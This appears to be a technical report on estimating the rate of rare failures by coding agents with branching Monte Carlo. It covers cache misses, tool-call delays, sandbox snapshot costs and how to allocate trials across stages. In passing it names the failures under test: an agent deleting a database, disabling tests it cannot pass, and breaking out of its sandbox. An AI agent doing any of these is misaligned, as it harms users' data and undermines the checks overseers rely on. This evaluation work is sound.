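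Copies can also miss the cache because they reach a different machine. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that two requests share a cache only if they have the same prefix and land on the same machine, and recommends labelling related requests with a common key to improve routing. A tester with several servers has the same problem. Sending all copies to the server that holds their prefix preserves cache hits but may overload that server.

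On Anthropic's API, changing the model's reasoning effort generally invalidates the cached messages, and changing a tool's description invalidates the entire cache. A tester should keep both fixed between the original run and its copies anyway, because otherwise the copies would no longer continue the same process.

### Models that cannot go back to an earlier point

Copying is harder with some recent hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer summarizes everything read so far in one fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token, instead of storing keys and values for every token. This saves memory and compute on long texts, but the server can't recover the state after step 30 from the state after step 40. It can resume only from a point where it saved the state, and it has to reread everything after that point.

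Shirokikh and Nikolenko (2026), in *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving*, calculate how much rereading this causes. If a server saves M states at even intervals along a prefix of N tokens, and a new request is equally likely to diverge anywhere, the server rereads about N/(2(M + 1)) tokens on average. With nine saved states in a 60,000-token prefix, it rereads about 3,000 tokens on average and 6,000 at worst. They prove that even spacing is optimal in this case, and give an algorithm that finds the best positions when some points of divergence are more likely than others.

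An agent's copies diverge only between steps, and often only at levels the tester chose beforehand. Saving the state at those points would eliminate the rereading.

Saved states take up a lot of space. For Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with 9 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues report that saving a state every 1,024 tokens over 32,000 tokens takes 1.6 GB, compared with 1.1 GB for the keys and values of the same text. At about 50 MB per state, saving one after every step of the 40-step run would take 2 GB.

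Existing servers save few states and often delete them before a copy needs them. Pan and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens under the least-recently-used rule:

- A run reaches turn 8, and the tester then copies it from the end of turn 1. Each request since then has resumed from the newest saved state, so the state from turn 1 looks old, and the server has deleted it.
- A run waits for a slow tool while other runs continue. Its newest state is now older than theirs, so it is the first to go, although the run will need it as soon as the tool finishes.

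The first problem doesn't arise in the same way with ordinary attention models, because every request uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so an ongoing run keeps its whole history in recent use. The second problem affects both kinds of model, because the rule depends only on the time of last use. Prefixes go unused during tool calls that take minutes, which are common enough to matter, and while they wait for the end of a stage.

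Pan and colleagues' system, HiState, keeps older states on disk and chooses which to delete based on how much rereading the deletion would cause and how long ago a request last used the entry. Pan and colleagues replayed two sets of real coding sessions on Qwen3.5-9B, one of them the Codex part of TraceLab, and compared HiState with a system that also stored entries on disk but deleted the least recently used ones first.

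Among the requests where HiState found noticeably more in the cache, the average wait for the first token fell from 2.66 to 1.29 seconds on one set and from 1.77 to 0.96 seconds on the other. The median wait over all requests barely changed, because most requests in these sessions continue where the last one stopped. The gain could be larger in a branching test, where every copy goes back to a saved point, but Pan and colleagues did not measure this.

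Their estimates of loading times are also useful to a tester who wants to keep prefixes for a long time. Loading one state from disk would take about 11 milliseconds. Keys and values would take longer because all of them must be loaded. For a 60,000-token prefix, that would take about 0.4 seconds from disk or 0.03 seconds from ordinary memory. These figures are calculated from typical transfer speeds, not measured, and larger models store more per token.

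OpenAI's newest models may have a related problem, though the evidence is a single user's report. OpenAI's guide describes automatic reuse of prefixes that end at an earlier message. But a post on the company's user forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, reports that GPT-5.6 missed the cache when only the beginning of an earlier prompt matched. This happened with prefixes of about 3,900 to 45,000 tokens and with gaps between requests as short as three seconds. Copies made from an earlier step of a finished run send requests of this kind, so a tester should check the number of cached tokens on a few copies before planning a large experiment that relies on cache hits.

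### What misses do to the gain

The database example had 30 steps, 40 copies and a gain of 5.6 when measured in steps. The table gives the example's input cost, with 2,000 new tokens per step and the same pass rates. In every case, naive runs get their usual cache hits.

| Prices | Every copy hits | Only the first copy from each saved run misses | Every copy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at 1/10, no charge for writing | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
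| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

With no cache anywhere, the gain was 4.7. If every copy misses the cache, the gain is smaller, because the copies must recompute their prefixes in full while the naive runs still benefit from caching. The loss is moderate here because each copy can miss the cache only once, and most of the compute goes to trials that run to the end after failing to reach a level.

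Cache misses are harder to avoid in the adaptive method that replaces the worst run with a copy of a better one. The tester branches from finished runs, at a step that depends on the removed run's score. With 100 starting runs and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs about 921 replacements one after another. A replacement that starts halfway through a 40-step run takes about nine minutes at TraceLab's average speed, so a finished run may wait for hours before the tester copies it. Keeping all 100 transcripts cached would take 8 million tokens, more than five times the cache capacity of Pan and colleagues' test server.

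This method's gain was 194 when counted in steps, if every replacement started halfway through a run. If we count input cost instead, and cache reads are a tenth of the normal input price, such a replacement costs 67% as much as a full run when it hits the cache and 82% when it misses. The gain is then about 151 if all the replacements hit the cache and about 127 if none do.

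## Coding agents that wait on tools: uneven step costs and long calls

A cache miss delays a copy by a few seconds, but a test suite or a large build can delay it by several minutes, during which the model writes nothing and the sandbox stays occupied. Tool calls add little to token use but a lot to sandbox time and elapsed time. Their duration also varies far more than that of the model's work, so some stages of a branching experiment take much more compute than others, and a few slow trials can delay the rest.

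### How long the calls take

In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took an average of 16.8 seconds per step, but only 0.1 seconds in the median step. A few long calls account for the difference. Among Claude's calls, 70% finished within a second and together took less than 1% of the tool time, while the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute took 92% of it. Across Claude and Codex, calls over a minute averaged a little more than five minutes.

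Codex's figures are less extreme, with 3.1% of calls lasting over a minute and taking 61% of the time. This may be partly because Codex often starts a long command and then checks on it with further calls, so one slow command is logged as several shorter calls. Those checks make up 89% of the running time logged for Codex's tools.

An unattended test would have somewhat fewer long calls. Claude's durations include calls in which the agent asks the user a question and waits for the answer. For Codex, about 19% of the time around tool calls fell outside the tools' own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of it was spent waiting for permission.

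A tool's name is a poor predictor of how long a call will take. The median call to Claude's command-line tool takes less than a second, but calls range from milliseconds to minutes because the same tool lists files and runs test suites. To predict a long call, a tester has to look at the command itself.

### Why the measured shares disagree

Other groups have measured what share of an agent's time goes to tools. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures it for coding agents on a self-hosted model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Code with two models on tasks from code repositories. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three harnesses, the programs that run the loop around the model. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that search the web or query databases.

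| Source | Tasks | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily coding work | 60% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 35% |
| Yu and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 40% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-Marathon (very long coding tasks) | 24% on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | SWE-rebench (software repair) | 20% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash |
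| Park and colleagues | Software repair, command line, web research | 13% to 48% |
| Bai and colleagues | Customer service, general questions, web browsing | 16%, 19%, 37% |

The share of step time spent on tools depends on the speed of the model as well as the tools. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average step has 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time, so tools take 59% of the time. With the same tools, that share would be 75% if the model were twice as fast and 42% if it were half as fast.

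The studies also count different things. Zheng and colleagues' figures leave out the time it takes to start the container and the agent, which was 31% to 48% of total task time. Including it lowers the tools' share to between 13% and 24%. Bai and colleagues' 16% for customer service reflects a two-second minimum tool time that they chose for the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real databases.

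The share depends mostly on the task. On SWE-Marathon, it ranged from 3.6% for writing a decompression program to 74% for training a small model, and the median was 12%, half the mean. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, single tasks ranged from 0% to 86%. Park and colleagues found their highest figure, 48%, with one harness on Terminal-Bench, so the harness, the program around the model, also makes a difference.

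These shares cannot replace a measurement on the task under test. The tester needs the average time per trial in each stage and can estimate it roughly from the first batch of runs.

### Dividing trials among stages of unequal cost

Stages are unlikely to take equal time. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the agents mostly read files in the first 30% of a run and made command-line calls most often between 40% and 80% of the way through. Running tests took 73% of the command-line time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. A stage that covers testing can therefore take many times as long as one that covers file reading.

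Suppose stage k has pass probability q_k and n_k trials, and each of its trials costs c_k on average. By the short variance formula for a chain of stages, the squared relative error is the sum of the terms

(1 − q_k)/(q_k·n_k),

and the cost is the sum of the terms n_k·c_k.

One more trial in stage k lowers the squared error by about (1 − q_k)/(q_k·n_k²) and costs c_k. At the best division, a unit of compute must reduce the error equally in every stage, since otherwise the tester could move some compute to a stage where it does more good. Setting (1 − q_k)/(q_k·n_k²·c_k) to the same value in every stage gives

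n_k proportional to √( (1 − q_k)/(q_k·c_k) ).

Shortle and Chen's rule for stages that take unequal amounts of compute is the same, except that it leaves out the factor 1 − q_k, which is close to 1 when passes are rare. A stage that takes four times as much compute per trial as another with the same pass probability should get half as many trials.

With this division, the work-normalised variance is the square of the sum of √(c_k(1 − q_k)/q_k). With an equal number of trials at every stage, it is the product of the sum of (1 − q_k)/q_k and the sum of c_k. Each row of the table compares the two divisions at the same precision, for six stages with the same pass probability.

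| Cost of a trial in each stage | Equal division | Best division | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100 in each stage | 181, 128, 104, 90, 81, 74 | 7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 20 | 100 in each stage | 158 in each cheap stage, 35 in the last | 40% |

The tester can ignore gentle increases in compute from stage to stage, but the rule is worth using when one stage needs 20 times as much compute as the others. A rough estimate of that stage's compute is enough. A tester who believes the last stage needs 10 times as much compute as the others, when it needs 20 times as much, uses only 3% more compute in total than the best division would.

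Pass rates also affect how trials should be divided among the stages. In the database example, the average trial takes 26, 17.5 and 10 steps in the three stages, and the pass rates are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10. The last stage takes the fewest steps and has the lowest pass rate, so it should get more than twice as many trials as either of the others. Changing from 20 trials in each stage to 16, 16 and 38 uses about the same number of steps and raises the gain from 5.6 to 6.6. The tester would need to know the pass rates in advance or estimate them from a small pilot.

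### Dropping runs before a long call

The 40% saving depends on each trial stopping when its stage ends. Under the run-out rule, trials that miss continue to the end of the run, so they also go through the compute-heavy stage.

Suppose trials continue past the end of their stage, the costs are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20, and the pass probability is 0.2. The average trial costs between 17 and 20.2 in every stage, because most trials incur the cost of 20. Dividing the trials unevenly among the stages saves only about 0.1%. The whole experiment costs 4.5 times as much as it would if trials stopped at the end of their stage.

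So it helps more to get rid of unpromising runs before the long call begins, which Russian roulette can do without bias.

In the version of the database example where the last ten steps are ten times slower than the others, the gain measured in sandbox time was 4.2. If the tester applies roulette at step 20 to the runs that have not logged in, keeping each with probability 1/5, the gain rises to 7.5 because, on average, four-fifths of those runs no longer take up a sandbox during the slow steps.

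This works so well in the example because runs that have not logged in never delete the database. A starting run has weight 1/20, which roulette raises to 1/4, so if one of these runs deleted the database by another route, that single failure would add 0.25 to an estimate that should be 0.005. The estimate would still be right on average, but most experiments would miss the other route and a few would greatly overestimate how often it occurs.

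A tester can also put a level right after a long call, so that the copies inherit its result instead of each running it again. This helps when the stage with the long call gets fewer trials than the stages after it. If trials stop at the end of their stage and every stage has the same number of trials, for example 20, it saves nothing, since 20 trials run the call either way. Copying a trial at that point also requires copying its sandbox, including anything the call changed.

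### Random durations and the compute bill

Tool times vary from run to run even on the same task. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with the same agent. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and each produced a different solution.

This variation hardly affects the total compute. The three runs average 294 seconds, so a ten-hour budget allows about 122 runs. If half the runs took a few seconds and half took nearly ten minutes, with the same average, the budget would still allow about 122, because long and short runs balance out over many repetitions. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs, so only their average duration matters.

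Glynn and Whitt's framework covers this case because it treats a simulation's compute and result as random and allows them to depend on each other. Even if slow runs fail more often than fast ones, multiplying the variance by the average compute is still the right way to compare methods when the budget is large. The same holds for branching if the whole branching experiment is treated as one repetition.

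Heavy tails make the total tool time of a single experiment slightly less predictable. At Claude's rate, an experiment with 400 trials of ten calls each would have about 196 calls longer than a minute, give or take 14. If those long calls all took about the same time, the total tool time would usually be within 7% of what was expected.

### Waiting for the slowest trial

Elapsed time doesn't average out in this way, because a fixed-effort stage has to wait for all its trials.

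Suppose a stage runs 100 trials in parallel, and each trial makes 10 tool calls. At Claude's rate, about 49 of the 1,000 calls last more than a minute. About 60% of the trials have no long call, but the stage lasts as long as its slowest trial, and the chance that no trial has a long call is practically zero. Even with five trials in parallel, 92% of stages have at least one long call.

If every long call takes five minutes, other calls take no time, and the model takes 11.5 seconds per step, the average trial lasts 4.4 minutes and the slowest of 100 lasts about 16 minutes. If the tester keeps all 100 sandboxes running for the whole stage, they do useful work only 28% of the time.

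Four stages of this kind take about 63 minutes, and a hundred naive runs of 40 steps, started together, take about 38 minutes. The branching experiment has to wait for the slowest run in every stage, while naive Monte Carlo waits only once. Branching still takes less than twice as long, because the slowest naive run has about six long calls.

If P is 1 in 10,000 and each stage has a pass probability of 0.1, the four stages of 100 trials are as precise as about 24,300 naive runs. Those runs would take about three days on 100 sandboxes, and finishing them in 63 minutes would take roughly 7,000 sandboxes at once. For a rare failure, waiting at the end of stages therefore seldom makes branching slower than equally precise naive Monte Carlo. The waiting matters mainly for the choice between branching designs.

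The adaptive method that Bréhier and colleagues analysed loses the most time. Replacing ten of 100 runs at a time takes about 88 rounds at this P, and nearly every round includes a long call. If the replacements start halfway through a 40-step run on average, a round takes about 17 minutes, and the experiment takes about 25 hours once the starting runs finish. Replacing one run at a time would take more than five days. Fixed effort with four stages reaches a similar precision in about an hour and a quarter, but it needs about 390 trials per stage and as many sandboxes.

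### Copying without waiting

Fixed splitting avoids the wait. How much time this saves depends on how the tester assigns the copies to sandboxes.

The simplest arrangement is depth-first. Each starting run gets one sandbox, which executes that run and then its copies, one after another. This needs little storage but divides the work very unevenly among sandboxes. With four stages, a pass probability of 0.1 and ten copies per pass, 90 of 100 starting runs end after one trial. The other ten average 31 trials each. At 4.4 minutes per trial, 31 trials take more than two hours in one sandbox, about twice as long as fixed effort takes, even with fixed effort's waiting included.

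A shared queue works better. Any free sandbox takes the next copy, whichever starting run it came from. The 400 trials then take each sandbox about 17 minutes, plus some time at the end while the last few chains of copies finish. Taking the copies from the deepest level first keeps the number of saved states low.

The drawback is that the number of trials is unstable, as in fixed splitting. A tester can limit this by adjusting the splitting factor as results come in. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the number of copies doesn't depend on anything that happens later. For example, if passes turn out to be more common than expected, the tester can make ten copies of the first run to arrive and six of a later one. The copies then have unequal weights, which adds some variance.

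Starting the next stage from the first 90 trials that finish and ignoring the other 10 gives the fast trials too much weight. If slow trials pass more or less often than fast ones, this biases the estimate.

Using fewer stages also shortens the wait. When P is 1 in 10,000 and trials that miss run to the end, the gain is 118 with four stages and 178 with ten. Going from ten stages to four therefore removes 60% of the waits but takes about 50% more compute for the same precision. That is reasonable when sandboxes are plentiful and someone needs the answer the same day.

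### Starting calls early

A different remedy is to shorten the long calls. Yu and colleagues built a system in which a small model guesses the agent's next tool calls and runs them in advance in private copies of the sandbox. The system returns a result only if the agent then makes exactly that call and the files the call read have not changed since. With this system, agents finished 1.31 times as fast on SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times as fast on Terminal-Bench.

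The speedup from hiding tool time depends on how much of the run tools take up. If tools take a share f of the elapsed time, hiding all of it makes the run 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.54 times at f = 35%. On SWE-Marathon, tasks that spent less than 15% of their time in tools ran 1.07 times as fast on average, and tasks that spent more than 40% ran 1.60 times as fast.

Bai and colleagues use the agent's own model to guess the next tool call. Shortly after the model starts reasoning about a step, their system copies the request and forces the copy to output a tool call immediately. With Qwen3-32B, the copy named the right tool in 75% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the task. The arguments were often wrong that early, so the system waits until the model is more confident before running anything. This cut the 95th-percentile time by 18% on a set of general questions.

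Making tool calls early reduces waiting but not sandbox compute, because every wrong guess wastes some. Testers also need to know whether the agent still behaves the same. Yu and colleagues checked 4,010 of their system's decisions and found no wrongly accepted results, so the error rate is below 0.075% at 95% confidence.

That is good enough for everyday use, and the agents solved the same share of SWE-bench tasks with and without the system. These results are weaker evidence that the system preserves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An error rate of 0.075% per call would affect 3% of 40-call runs, 300 times as many as end in the failure. Most such errors would probably be harmless, but the audit can't show that the rate of a rare failure stays the same.

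### Cutting off slow runs

Stopping runs at a time limit biases the estimate if slow runs fail more or less often than fast ones.

Suppose one run in ten is slow, slow runs end in the failure 1 time in 50, and other runs end in it 1 time in 300. The overall failure probability P is then 1 in 200. If the tester stops the slow runs and leaves them out, the estimate is 1 in 300, which is a third too low. If the tester stops them and counts them as runs that didn't fail, the estimate is 40% too low. More runs don't correct either estimate, because the bias is the same at any sample size.

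In branching, the error compounds across stages. If the limit removes a tenth of the would-be passing trials in each of four stages, the estimate is 34% too low.

Slow runs may differ from fast ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with Haiku and 97% with GLM, and in one case 56 times. These repeats took 7% of the run time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. An agent that can't get its tests to pass might be more inclined to delete or disable them. Zheng and colleagues did not look at this, but a tester interested in that kind of failure should keep the slow runs, because it may be most likely there.

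A time limit on the whole experiment biases the average much less than a time limit on each run. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990), in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations*, studied a single computer that does one run after another until time t, then averages the completed runs. The bias shrinks faster than 1/t as t grows, because the limit cuts off only the last run.

Giving each of many sandboxes a short time limit is more like limiting the length of every run. With 100 sandboxes running for an hour each, every sandbox may finish only three or four runs, and the run that the deadline cuts off is more likely than average to be a slow one. Adding sandboxes doesn't remove this bias. *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1991) shows that, unless there is a maximum run length, the estimate is guaranteed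 to converge on the true value only if some processors continue past any fixed deadline.

A simple rule that works is to start no new runs after the deadline, let those already started finish, and pool all the runs. Whether a run starts can't depend on how long it will take or how it will end, so with enough sandboxes the pooled estimate comes out right. However, the finishing time is uncertain, and the wait can be long. In Yu and colleagues' work, 7 of 18 SWE-Marathon tasks were still running when they reached a six-hour limit.

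Russian roulette can replace a hard limit here too. Once a call reaches a set duration, the tester keeps the run with some probability, such as 1/4. This causes no bias, because the decision depends only on the time already spent.

A one-minute threshold would be a mistake. About 40% of ten-call trials have a call that long, so roulette would save roughly 40% of the stage's time but more than double its variance. Roulette suits calls that are both very long and very rare, such as one that has already run for an hour. It doesn't speed up the survivors, so the stage may still have to wait for them.

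A limit causes no bias if the deployed agent runs under the same limit. For example, if the deployed agent's software stops every command after ten minutes and returns an error, the test should do the same, because the agent's reaction to the error is part of the behaviour that P describes.

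## Copying the sandbox: what restore time does to the number of levels

Each copy of a run needs its own sandbox in the state the original had reached. Copying a transcript takes almost no time, and a cache miss adds only a few seconds. Rebuilding the sandbox takes from a few milliseconds to many minutes, depending on what the tester copies and how, so it usually makes up most of the fork cost, r.

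A fork cost also sets a best number of levels, beyond which branching becomes less efficient.

### What each method copies

Files are the easy part of a sandbox to copy. An agent may also have started a web server, opened a debugger or loaded a dataset into memory, and a copy of the disk includes none of this running state. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two programs for running coding agents, keep each session in a Docker container. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), forking such a session means stopping the container, saving its files as an image and starting a new container from that image, which discards everything in memory.

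*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) also left running programs out of its copies, archiving a coding task's files and the agent's transcript. Across 106 copies, restoring took 9.7 seconds on average, with a median of 6.8 and a 95th percentile of 20.8 seconds.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed six methods on recorded searches in which a coding agent saves and restores its sandbox at almost every step. The table gives their averages, with Akewar and Ranjan's in the top row. CRIU is a Linux tool that writes running programs to disk and loads them again.

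| Method | What it copies | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| RippleCP | Files and transcript | 4.4 s | 9.7 s |
| File copy and replay | Files, then runs the earlier commands again | 0.3 s | 14.2 s |
| File copy and CRIU | Files and running programs | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Whole virtual machine | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| CubeSandbox | Whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
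| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

CubeSandbox and E2B stop the agent for 0.7 to 1.3 seconds at each save, depending on the task. DeltaBox is Dong and colleagues' own system. It is faster because it copies only what has changed. On average, a step in these searches changed 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox works as follows:

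1. Between two actions, it freezes the layer of the file system that holds recent changes and puts an empty layer on top. New changes go into the empty layer.
2. It makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.
3. While the model writes its next message, it saves the duplicate to disk as a backup.
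4. To restore, it switches back to the old file layers and makes a new process from the frozen duplicate.

Making up to 64 copies of one state took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. When the system had already deleted the frozen duplicate to free memory, it restored the state from disk in 9.3 milliseconds. These are the developers' own figures, but even if they were ten times too low, each copy or restore would take a fraction of a second.

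Restore time also increases with the sandbox's memory use. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) restored 50 snapshots of containers with different Python packages already loaded. The times fitted a straight line of 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds. A desktop sandbox with 4 GB of memory would take about 13 seconds if the same line held at that size, though the snapshots in the test were probably much smaller.

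Sivaraman and colleagues needed 17.4 seconds to start a container from an image that was not yet on the machine, and downloading and unpacking one layer took 15 of those seconds. A tester can avoid most of that delay by keeping the image on every machine that will run copies.

Memory also limits how many copies can run at once. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) forks entire desktop workspaces, including the browser, open windows and connections between local programs. Its copies share unchanged memory and add about 0.5 GB each, compared with about 1 GB with CRIU, so a stage of 100 trials would take about 50 GB instead of 100 GB. In one test, a full batch of CRIU copies didn't fit in a server's 256 GB of memory, and running smaller batches took 2.4 times as long.

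### The fork cost in the formula

Under the stage-only rule, a trial takes C/m, where C is the average cost of a run and m the number of stages. If starting each trial takes a further r, the nm trials together take nm(C/m + r), or n(C + m·r). Multiplying by the relative variance, m(1 − q)/(nq), gives the work-normalised variance:

m × ((1 − q)/q) × (C + m·r).

Adding levels lowers m(1 − q)/q towards ln(1/P) but raises C + m·r without limit. The table gives the number of stages that minimises their product, and the gain over naive Monte Carlo at that number.

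| Fork cost (r) | P = 1 in 100 | P = 1 in 10,000 | P = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit, gain 21 | no limit, gain 1,086 | no limit, gain 72,400 |
| 0.05C | 8 stages, gain 11 | 13 stages, gain 452 | 17 stages, gain 25,400 |
| 0.5C | 4 stages, gain 3.8 | 7 stages, gain 116 | 10 stages, gain 5,600 |
| 2C | 3 stages, gain 1.3 | 6 stages, gain 35 | 9 stages, gain 1,600 |

Like the earlier table for free forks, this table assumes a perfect progress score and enough trials for the short variance formula to hold. A poor score would lower the gains.

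At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the best pass probability falls from 0.49 when r is 0.05C to 0.27 when r is 0.5C and 0.22 when r is 2C. The last value is close to the 0.2 that Lagnoux derived for trials that each take a full run. When m·r is much larger than C, C + m·r is nearly m·r, and the formula becomes m²r(1 − q)/q. This is the formula for full-run trials with r in place of C, so it has the same optimum. Each trial then takes about the same time whichever level it starts from, because restoring the sandbox takes most of that time.

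Using too many stages can waste a lot of compute when forks are slow. When r is 0.5C and P is 1 in 10,000, using 30 stages instead of seven halves the gain from 116 to 58. When r is 0.05C, 30 stages still give a gain of 371, compared with 452 for 13 stages.

The formula also adds r to each first-stage trial, although these trials start in a fresh sandbox whose start-up time is already part of C. The table therefore slightly understates the gain. Without the extra r, the gain at r = 2C and P = 1 in 10,000 would be about 42 instead of 35.

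Branching uses less compute than naive Monte Carlo only if starting a copy takes less time than 0.54 whole runs at a failure rate of 1 in 10, 2.7 runs at 1 in 100, and 76 runs at 1 in 10,000.

### Measured times as a share of a run

The table's smallest non-zero fork cost, 0.05C, corresponds to a 30-second fork in a ten-minute run or a six-minute fork in a two-hour run. The measured systems fork much faster than that. The next table adds up the save and restore times for each method. It counts a full save for every copy, although copies of the same run can share one.

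The gains are calculated for a P of 1 in 10,000 and 20 stages. At Zhu and colleagues' average of 28 seconds per step, a ten-minute run has about 21 steps, so it has room for few more than 20 stages.

| Method | Time per copy | Share of a ten-minute run | Gain | Share of a two-hour run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free forks | 0 | 0 | 855 | 0 | 855 |
| DeltaBox | 0.013 s | 0.002% | 854 | 0.0002% | 855 |
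| E2B | 1.5 s | 0.25% | 814 | 0.02% | 851 |
| Firecracker snapshot | 3.2 s | 0.54% | 772 | 0.04% | 847 |
| RippleCP | 14.1 s | 2.3% | 582 | 0.20% | 823 |
| Image not yet on the machine | 17.4 s | 2.9% | 541 | 0.24% | 815 |

Copying files the slow way loses a tester about a third of the gain with ten-minute runs and about 4% with two-hour runs. The loss is even smaller under the run-out rule, where trials that miss continue to the end, because the trials take longer. RippleCP's 14 seconds would lower the gain from 178 to 168 with ten stages and ten-minute runs, and from 5.6 to 5.5 in the database example, with 28 seconds per step.

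Restore time completely cancels the advantage of branching only if the failure is fairly common or the runs are very short. A 14-second fork cancels it at a failure rate of 1 in 10 if a run takes less than 26 seconds, and at 1 in 100 if a run takes about five seconds.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe saving and restoring as a serious bottleneck, and in their tests with E2B it took 41.5% of the running time. A search of 30 rounds made about 27 saves and 27 restores, which took roughly 40 seconds in total. The model and tools would then have taken just under a minute, or about two seconds per round. If each step took 28 seconds, saving and restoring with E2B after every step would add only about 5% to the running time.

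E2B is slower, but it may be the better choice for some safety tests because it gives each copy a separate virtual machine. DeltaBox restores programs inside a virtual machine that is already running, and Huang and colleagues' containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. When testing whether an agent can break out of its sandbox, separate machines make it less likely that one copy interferes with another. In a ten-minute run, using them lowers the gain only from 854 to 814.

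### Costs that a restore time leaves out

Saving takes longer when many runs save at once. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, saved the files and running programs of coding agents' containers during training. With hard disks, a save took 14 seconds on average when the system made 46 saves over a batch of 128 runs, and 39 seconds when it made 1,143. With solid-state disks, the average was between 5 and 7 seconds. The median run lasted 461 seconds, so a 39-second save takes over 8% as long as the median run.

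Fixed-effort branching is prone to this problem because all the copies in a stage can start together. Fixed splitting spreads the forks out.

Much of the work of saving a sandbox can happen while it is idle. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with solid-state disks, saving after every action took 4,975 seconds in total but delayed the agents by only 98 seconds, because the system saved while the model was generating output.

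A tester could also restore the sandbox while the model is generating its reply, because a new copy begins with a request to the model and doesn't need the sandbox until the reply contains a command. Model time averaged 11.5 seconds per step in Zhu and colleagues' data, longer than RippleCP's median restore of 6.8 seconds. Restoring during the model's reply only works if the program that runs the agent is outside the sandbox.

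The agent itself may add more hidden overhead. Akewar and Ranjan stopped coding agents partway through 12 tasks, restored them from saved states and timed how long they took to finish. The original runs averaged 233 seconds over three or four long turns, with 74% of that time spent in the first turn.

| Restored from | Copies | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the task | 24 | 227 s |
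| After turn 1 | 45 | 109 s |
| After turn 2 | 29 | 103 s |
| After turn 3 | 8 | 96 s |

Copies made after turn 3 took 96 seconds to finish, although the remaining turn had taken about five seconds in the original runs. Saving and restoring account for about 14 of the 96 seconds. Akewar and Ranjan conclude that a restored agent works things out again instead of continuing from where it stopped. In their paired comparison, saving the state after turn 1 cut the time to finish by 100 seconds, but saving it again a turn later gave no further reduction (−1.1 seconds, 95% interval −9.5 to 8.4).

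If all of the roughly 90 seconds counted toward forking, r would be about 0.39C for runs of this length, and the best gain at a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be about 140. If only the 14 seconds of saving and restoring counted, r would be about 0.06C and the best gain about 418. This is weak evidence, because the copies after turn 3 came from only three tasks. The result also depends on how the copy resumes. RippleCP rebuilt the agent's state from an archive, without its running programs.

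A copy that gets exactly the original messages should be less likely to repeat work. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed coding agents this way in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. A tester should still time a few copies through to the end, since the restore time may leave out most of the time that copying adds.

### Replay when the sandbox cannot be saved

When an environment can't save its state, the tester can start a fresh sandbox and rerun the original run's commands in order up to the point of the copy. The model doesn't have to regenerate the commands because they are in the transcript, so replay takes only the tool time of running them.

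Suppose tools take a share t of every run and the stages are equally long. A copy that starts stage k has k − 1 stages to replay, which takes t·C(k − 1)/m. Adding this up over all m stages, with n trials in each, gives n·C·t(m − 1)/2. The work-normalised variance is then

m × ((1 − q)/q) × C × (1 + t(m − 1)/2).

This is close to the formula with a fixed overhead per fork of r = t·C/2, because copies start about halfway through a run on average. The table gives the best number of stages and the gain for several values of t. The first three values are the tool shares for the median SWE-Marathon task, Terminal-Bench, and Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions. In the last row, replay takes as long as the original steps, including model time.

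| Share of the run that replay repeats (t) | P = 1 in 100 | P = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 stages, gain 11 | 12 stages, gain 435 |
| 40% | 5 stages, gain 7.3 | 8 stages, gain 241 |
| 60% | 4 stages, gain 6.0 | 7 stages, gain 187 |
| 100% | 4 stages, gain 4.6 | 7 stages, gain 131 |

So a tester without snapshots still gets a large gain on rare failures, though when t is 40% it is less than a quarter of the 1,086 that forks with no restore time would allow. Longer runs don't help, because replay time grows with the length of the run. In a two-hour run with 40% tool time, a copy that starts at the last of eight stages replays 42 minutes of commands.

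In short runs, restarting the agent's program can take about as long as replaying its commands. In Dong and colleagues' replay test, re-running the commands took 51% of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent and reloading its search indexes took 45%.

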